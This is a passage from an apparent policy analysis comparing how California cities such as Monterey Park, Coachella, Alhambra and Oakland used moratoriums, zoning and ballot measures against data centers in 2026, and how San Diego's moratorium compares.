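| Palm Springs | 26 August 2026 | Moratorium | 45 days, extendable to two years | Code silent on data centers | Extension unconfirmed |
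| Escondido | 2026 | Proposed moratorium | Not reported | No project | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Poway | 2026 | Process to keep data centers out | Not reported | No project reported | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Riverside | November 2026 | Zoning code that omits data centers | No end date | Residents' opposition | In force |
| Santa Clara | 2023 | City utility refuses new applications | No end date | Demand for power | City review starting |
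| Los Angeles County | 2026 | Proposed ban on the largest data centers | Permanent if adopted | No project reported | Adoption unconfirmed |
| San Diego | 27 October 2026 | Moratorium | 45 days, to about 11 December | 400 MW idea for Navy land | In force, extension unconfirmed |

The smaller cities of Baldwin Park, El Monte, Desert Hot Springs, Indio and Patterson, which are not in the table, had passed moratoriums by late August, according to KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells* (2026).

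### Monterey Park

Monterey Park has about 60,000 residents and lies eight miles east of downtown Los Angeles. In December 2024 the investment firm HMC StratCap bought land there in a mostly vacant business park, where it planned a data center of about 247,000 square feet. It would have drawn 49.5 MW, according to CoStar News' *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles* (2026). That is about twice as much as all the San Diego region's data centers combined.

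A data center proposed in Monterey Park would have used three times as much electricity as the entire city, and the nearest home was less than 500 feet away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data* (2026). The plans included 24 diesel generators and a substation that the developer would pay for. The city at first proposed a mitigated negative declaration, the shorter kind of environmental study. After residents objected, the developer agreed to a full environmental impact report and promised to build a public park, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026).

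City planners worked on the proposal for about two years before it appeared on a council agenda. Many residents heard about it only in late 2025, from neighbors or social media, and they were as angry about the secrecy as about the generators. San Diego now requires staff to tell the council about a proposed data center within seven days, which could prevent a similar surprise.

Union members spoke in favor of the project at council meetings, and one resident who had worked in data centers called them "quiet, secure, low impact neighbors." Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* put the expected tax revenue at about $5 million a year, or roughly $83 per resident.

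Monterey Park's city council adopted a 45-day moratorium on 21 January 2026. In the state's record of the later extension, City of Monterey Park's *Moratorium Prohibiting Pending and New Data Centers* (2026), the city said it was no longer processing pending applications or accepting new ones. The San Juan Capistrano decision had held that Section 65858 does not let a city stop processing applications, so HMC StratCap had a promising argument against that part of the moratorium.

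In February the developer's lawyer accused Monterey Park council members of bias and warned that drafting a ballot measure against data centers would amount to campaigning against the project. On 4 March the council still put a ban on the June ballot, told staff to draft an ordinance that could take effect sooner, and extended the moratorium to January 2027. City Attorney Karl Berger called this the "belt, suspenders and girdle approach," according to LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers as it braces for possible*. He said the developer did not seem to have vested rights, since it had filed an application but the city had not scheduled a hearing.

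Later that month, HMC StratCap withdrew the application and said it would not fight the measure, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*. No judge had to decide whether the city had acted legally, so San Diego can't cite Monterey Park as proof that a moratorium like this one would survive in court.

The council unanimously passed three ordinances in April that banned data centers throughout the city. Voters then approved Measure NDC on 2 June with 88% of the vote, 10,321 to 1,362. The measure had no organized opposition, and the votes cast equaled only about a fifth of the city's population, so the result may not reflect the views of residents who didn't vote.

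The council had already passed a ban, but a later council could have repealed it, whereas only voters can repeal Measure NDC. Councilmember Jose Sanchez also thought a popular vote would be better evidence in court of what residents wanted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026). But a judge deciding whether the ban was legal might not give that evidence much weight, because voters generally can't use a local measure to do what the constitution or state law forbids.

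The drawback is that mistakes are hard to fix. City staff acknowledged in March that one version of the measure would have covered only projects of an acre or more, CALÓ News reported. The final text, in the City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026* (2026), has no minimum acreage. It covers any building, or "dedicated space within a building," that houses a "large group" of networked computers for storing or processing large amounts of data remotely. It does not define how many computers make a large group. The council can write zoning rules to carry out the measure, but it could not simply vote to exempt a hospital's computer room that turned out to fall under the ban.

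### Coachella and Alhambra

Coachella's council helped create the project it later banned. Early in 2026 it approved an agreement with Stronghold Power Systems to set up a city-run electric utility, and the plans included a technology campus on the edge of the city. Stronghold intended to build six data centers there on about 450 acres, according to KVCR News' *Coachella extends data center moratorium as city moves toward possible ban*. The company's rejected application covered about 240 acres, perhaps because it was for only part of the campus.

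Residents began organizing against the campus in April. The Palm Springs Tribune (2026) reported that on 4 June the council adopted a 45-day moratorium and ended the agreement with Stronghold, although city officials had warned that doing so would very probably lead to a lawsuit. In July the council extended the moratorium to June 2027.

It needed little of that time. The Planning Commission recommended a ban in July, and the council gave the ordinance final approval on 26 August, 83 days after the moratorium began. Ramirez (2026), in *Coachella, Palm Springs Take Action On Data Centers*, reported that the ban would take effect 30 days after the vote, on 25 September.

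Coachella's ordinance defines a data center as a structure or site for computers or other equipment that stores, processes or transmits digital data, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella City Council Expected to Permanently Ban Data Centers Citywide* (2026). Because that definition could otherwise cover almost any office, the city exempted server rooms that support another business, along with the computer systems of schools, government agencies, hospitals and utilities.

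Stronghold's chief executive, Scott Bailey, was still objecting when the council took its final vote. He told the council that the first phase alone could have brought $54 million a year in public revenue, including money for schools and the local water district. This is the developer's own estimate, but even a fraction of it would have mattered in a city of just over 40,000 people. Mayor Frank Figueroa said the council was "fixing what we did wrong."

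Many residents also wanted a public vote, so that a future council could not bring data centers back. Coachella's staff studied Monterey Park's measure and advised against copying it. NBC Palm Springs' *Coachella Council Set to Take Up Permanent Data Center Ban* (2026) reports that an ordinance would take effect sooner and cost less than a special election, and that the council could change it if a new technology did not fit the ban. Figueroa still supports a vote.

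Alhambra followed its neighbor, Monterey Park. The council banned data centers around the beginning of June, when it updated the zoning code. At the end of July it put a ban on the November ballot, Gile (2026) reported in *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*. Measure DB asked voters to affirm the council's ban, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Measures Appearing on the Ballot November 3 2026* (2026). It was leading with 84% of the vote, 18,886 to 3,620, in a count that the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 published after the election in *洛杉磯郊區城市公投禁建資料中心 逾8成選民支持*. A future council will need voters' approval to change the ban.

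### Temporary moratoriums

Oakland's moratorium is already delaying proposals. KTVU reported that companies had asked the city about building data centers and that one developer was discussing putting one inside a downtown office building. Such a facility may resemble San Diego's existing data centers more than it resembles a 400 MW campus, so Oakland's experience could show whether a citywide halt blocks projects that few people would have noticed. A West Oakland group told the council that about 73% of the more than 400 residents it surveyed wanted a full ban. The group was campaigning against data centers, so its survey may not represent the city.

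In San Francisco, the Board of Supervisors' land use committee was preparing in November to vote on extending the city's 45-day moratorium by 10 months and 15 days, according to KALW. The original moratorium was due to end around 30 November, counting from the mayor's approval. It is unclear whether the full board approved the extension by then. If it did, the moratorium should run until about mid-October 2027.

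Gilroy's moratorium came too late to affect the project that led to it, since Amazon already had approval and was building. The council has made one permanent change. In August it voted to require more public outreach and a Planning Commission review for any project that needs an environmental impact report, the Gilroy Dispatch reported. The same change would do less in San Diego, where a by-right building might not need such a report. Gilroy is planning a full update of its zoning code, but in October it was still looking for a firm to do the work.

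Morgan Hill may have let its moratorium expire before extending it, which is a warning for San Diego. According to the same newspaper, the council adopted the moratorium on 26 August and voted to extend it on 21 October. If those dates are right and the city took no other step in between, the 45-day moratorium may have expired on 10 October, 11 days before the vote. A developer could then argue that there was nothing left to extend and that the state's limit on repeat moratoriums barred a new one.

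El Segundo, next to Los Angeles International Airport, extended its moratorium on the same day as Morgan Hill, even though the developer of a five-story data center there had withdrawn its application after a contentious meeting in July. El Observador reported that a local school board had voted in September to oppose data centers near schools. The developer could apply again if the moratorium ended, but without a pending application, El Segundo would have a harder time proving an immediate threat.

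Fairfield, between San Francisco and Sacramento, unanimously adopted an initial 45-day moratorium in November that bars staff from accepting, processing or approving data center applications. Moreno Valley followed on 17 November, and its city attorney expects to need an extension while the Planning Commission considers a permanent ban.

Palm Springs had a problem very similar to San Diego's. Its planning director, Chris Hadwin, told the council that the city's codes did not define data centers and left "ambiguity as to whether and how they are permitted." The city was already rewriting its zoning code, which Hadwin hopes to finish in the first half of 2027. The city's moratorium exempts computer equipment that is incidental to a building's main use, such as the servers in a hospital or hotel. The moratorium's first 45 days ended on 10 October, and it is unclear whether the council extended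 it.

### Escondido and Poway

Two other cities in San Diego County have also taken up the issue. In Escondido, about 30 miles north of downtown San Diego, Mayor Dane White said no data center developer had approached the city. He wanted a moratorium so that Escondido could decide where to allow data centers, if anywhere, according to KGTV (ABC 10 News). It is unclear whether the council adopted one.

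Like the county supervisors, Escondido's officials were drawing on their experience with battery storage, which the city had restricted near homes.

Poway, which borders San Diego on the northeast, has begun a process to prevent data centers from being built there. KGTV did not say whether the city would use its zoning code or another measure.

### Zoning, power and size limits

Riverside is relying on its ordinary zoning instead of a moratorium, so it does not have to prove an emergency or renew the measure after 45 days. Its zoning code does not list data centers as an approved use, even in industrial areas, and in November the city wrote its reading of the code into law. Councilman Philip Falcone, who opposes data centers, told KVCR News that this gave a committee time to work out a policy. He acknowledged that some of his colleagues "don't feel the same way."

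San Diego could not have relied on its own table of uses in the same way, because under its code, staff must find the closest category for a use the table omits.

Santa Clara owns its electric utility, Silicon Valley Power, and used its control of the power supply to turn away new data centers in 2023 without changing its zoning. Two more data centers were still in development there this autumn, according to KTVU's *San Francisco approves, other cities consider bans and reviews on data center*. San Diego does not have this option because it does not own its electric utility.

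Los Angeles County's supervisors have received a proposal to permanently ban "hyperscale" data centers but allow smaller ones. The ban would be more targeted than a citywide moratorium. But a county's zoning applies only outside city limits, so the ban would not cover the industrial cities around Los Angeles that are trying to attract data centers.

### How San Diego compares

San Diego is unusual because it acted in response to a project it could not stop. Some other cities had proposals that their own staff might have had to handle: Monterey Park had an application on file, Coachella had recently rejected one and was discussing another, and Oakland had requests from developers. Moreno Valley acted before any developer had appeared, as San Diego did on the land it controls.

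A lack of applicants weakens a city's case in court, but it makes the politics easier. San Diego had none, so its council avoided problems that other cities faced. In Monterey Park, HMC StratCap said it had bought land after talking with city staff about a data center. Coachella's council had to cancel an agreement, and Gilroy had to explain why one approved building could go ahead when the next could not.

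San Francisco lets existing data centers make repairs but not add capacity. News reports don't say whether San Diego's existing data centers can expand during the moratorium.

The cities also plan to use the extra time differently. Oakland, San Francisco, Gilroy and Palm Springs have said they will study data centers and write rules for them. Moreno Valley's council is considering a ban, and Councilwoman Cheylynda Barnard wants to make clear that "we don't want it here at all." Mayor Gloria's stated aim for San Diego is similar to that of the first four cities.

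But a city's aim can change while a moratorium is in force. Before its moratorium, Monterey Park had considered regulating data centers in the business park instead of banning them. Monterey Park and Coachella both went from a moratorium to a ban in about three months. A ban is also easier to explain at a crowded council meeting than a set of technical standards. If San Diego's working group is still arguing about setbacks next summer, council members will know that other cities settled the issue faster by banning data centers.

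### Why the measures spread

Local projects best explain the early cases. Residents of Monterey Park and Coachella organized against particular buildings, and their councils responded within months. Local projects also help explain the measures in El Segundo and Gilroy, but not why Moreno Valley acted when no developer had proposed a project there, or why Escondido was considering the same.

Some of those cities were probably learning from others. Organizers in Monterey Park hoped to inspire similar bans elsewhere, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026). San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, one of the groups behind the Monterey Park measure, works across the surrounding region, where Alhambra, Montebello, El Monte, Baldwin Park and South El Monte have adopted bans or moratoriums. Coachella's staff examined Monterey Park's measure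 in detail but recommended something else. Gilroy's staff have started to review how other California communities regulate data centers.

The measures also cluster geographically. Gilroy and Morgan Hill are neighbors, as are Coachella and Indio. These cities may have copied each other, or they may have acted at about the same time because neighboring cities often share a power supplier, a local newspaper and developers. State law makes copying easy, because Section 65858 gives every city the same initial 45 days and the same choice of extensions. A city attorney can adapt another city's ordinance in an afternoon, although the findings should describe local conditions.

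Public opinion has given councils little reason to resist. In a Pew Research Center survey released in September 2026, 60% of Americans said they would not be comfortable with a data center opening in their area. Earlier in the year, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building them in their communities. The questions differed, so the lower September figure doesn't show that opposition was fading. Another pollster found that 71% opposed a data center near their homes, up from 42% nine months before, according to Semafor's *California city bans data center construction as opposition grows nationwide*. That rise fits the timing of California's measures.

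These were national surveys, and San Diegans might answer differently. The local ballot measures of November 2026 are evidence of how people vote on actual proposals. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including Alhambra's, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centers. But most of these votes took place where people were already arguing about data centers, so the results probably overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

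The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 845 people where a $3 billion AI data center is under construction. Voters there rejected stricter reviews for large industrial projects by 325 to 105. The mayor expects the data center to pay $1.65 million a year in property tax, about six times what the town collected in 2024. The expected revenue may have persuaded some Harwood voters, but Stronghold's promise of $54 million a year did not save its project in Coachella. Unlike that project, Harwood's data center was already being built.

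### Whether projects move elsewhere

The data center industry says local bans send investment elsewhere. After the Monterey Park vote, Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the city was giving up jobs and tax revenue to "neighboring areas or other states." Opponents of data centers also worry that if a city rejects a project, it will be built just across the border, where the city's residents have no vote but may still breathe the exhaust.

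The Los Angeles Times reported in June that the City of Industry, Vernon, Santa Fe Springs and Commerce, all near Los Angeles, had moved to attract data centers and other industry with faster permits and tax incentives. Industry and Vernon have only about 300 permanent residents each, so few voters there could oppose a project. Most of the protest has come from the 16 cities and unincorporated communities that surround Industry.

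That shows projects could move, but not that they have. Vernon already had a new data center nearing completion in June, according to Baustin, but its builders must have started long before Monterey Park's ban. As of early December, there was no public sign that HMC StratCap had taken its 49.5 MW project to another city. When it withdrew, it said it wanted to find another use for the Monterey Park land. No new site had been reported for the data centers withdrawn in El Segundo or rejected in Coachella, either.

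Santa Clara offers a longer test because its utility has refused new applications for three years. Neighboring San Jose had 11 data center applications under review this autumn, and some of those companies might have preferred Santa Clara's cheaper power. But San Jose is a large city in the middle of Silicon Valley and would probably have attracted data centers anyway. To measure the effect of Santa Clara's refusals, a researcher would need to know where each company first tried to build, which developers seldom reveal.

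Losses to other states are even harder to trace to local bans. California has about 300 data centers, the third most in the country, but companies already plan fewer and smaller ones there than in states such as Virginia and Texas because of high electricity rates, expensive land and regulation. A developer who builds in Texas may never have seriously considered San Diego, given SDG&E's high rates.

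Planners in Adelanto, a city in the Mojave Desert, proposed zoning changes that could allow data centers, and some council members toured one in San Diego. In August, after residents objected, the Planning Commission recommended against the changes, but the council can still adopt them.

A 45-day moratorium is unlikely to drive away a project that would take years to plan and build. A two-year moratorium or a ban could matter more, particularly if the developer could find a site elsewhere in San Diego County. Moving the project might protect the homes next to the original site, but SDG&E serves most of the county. If a large data center moved to Escondido, San Diegans would still share the same grid and much of the same risk to their electric bills, while Escondido would receive the municipal share of the property tax.
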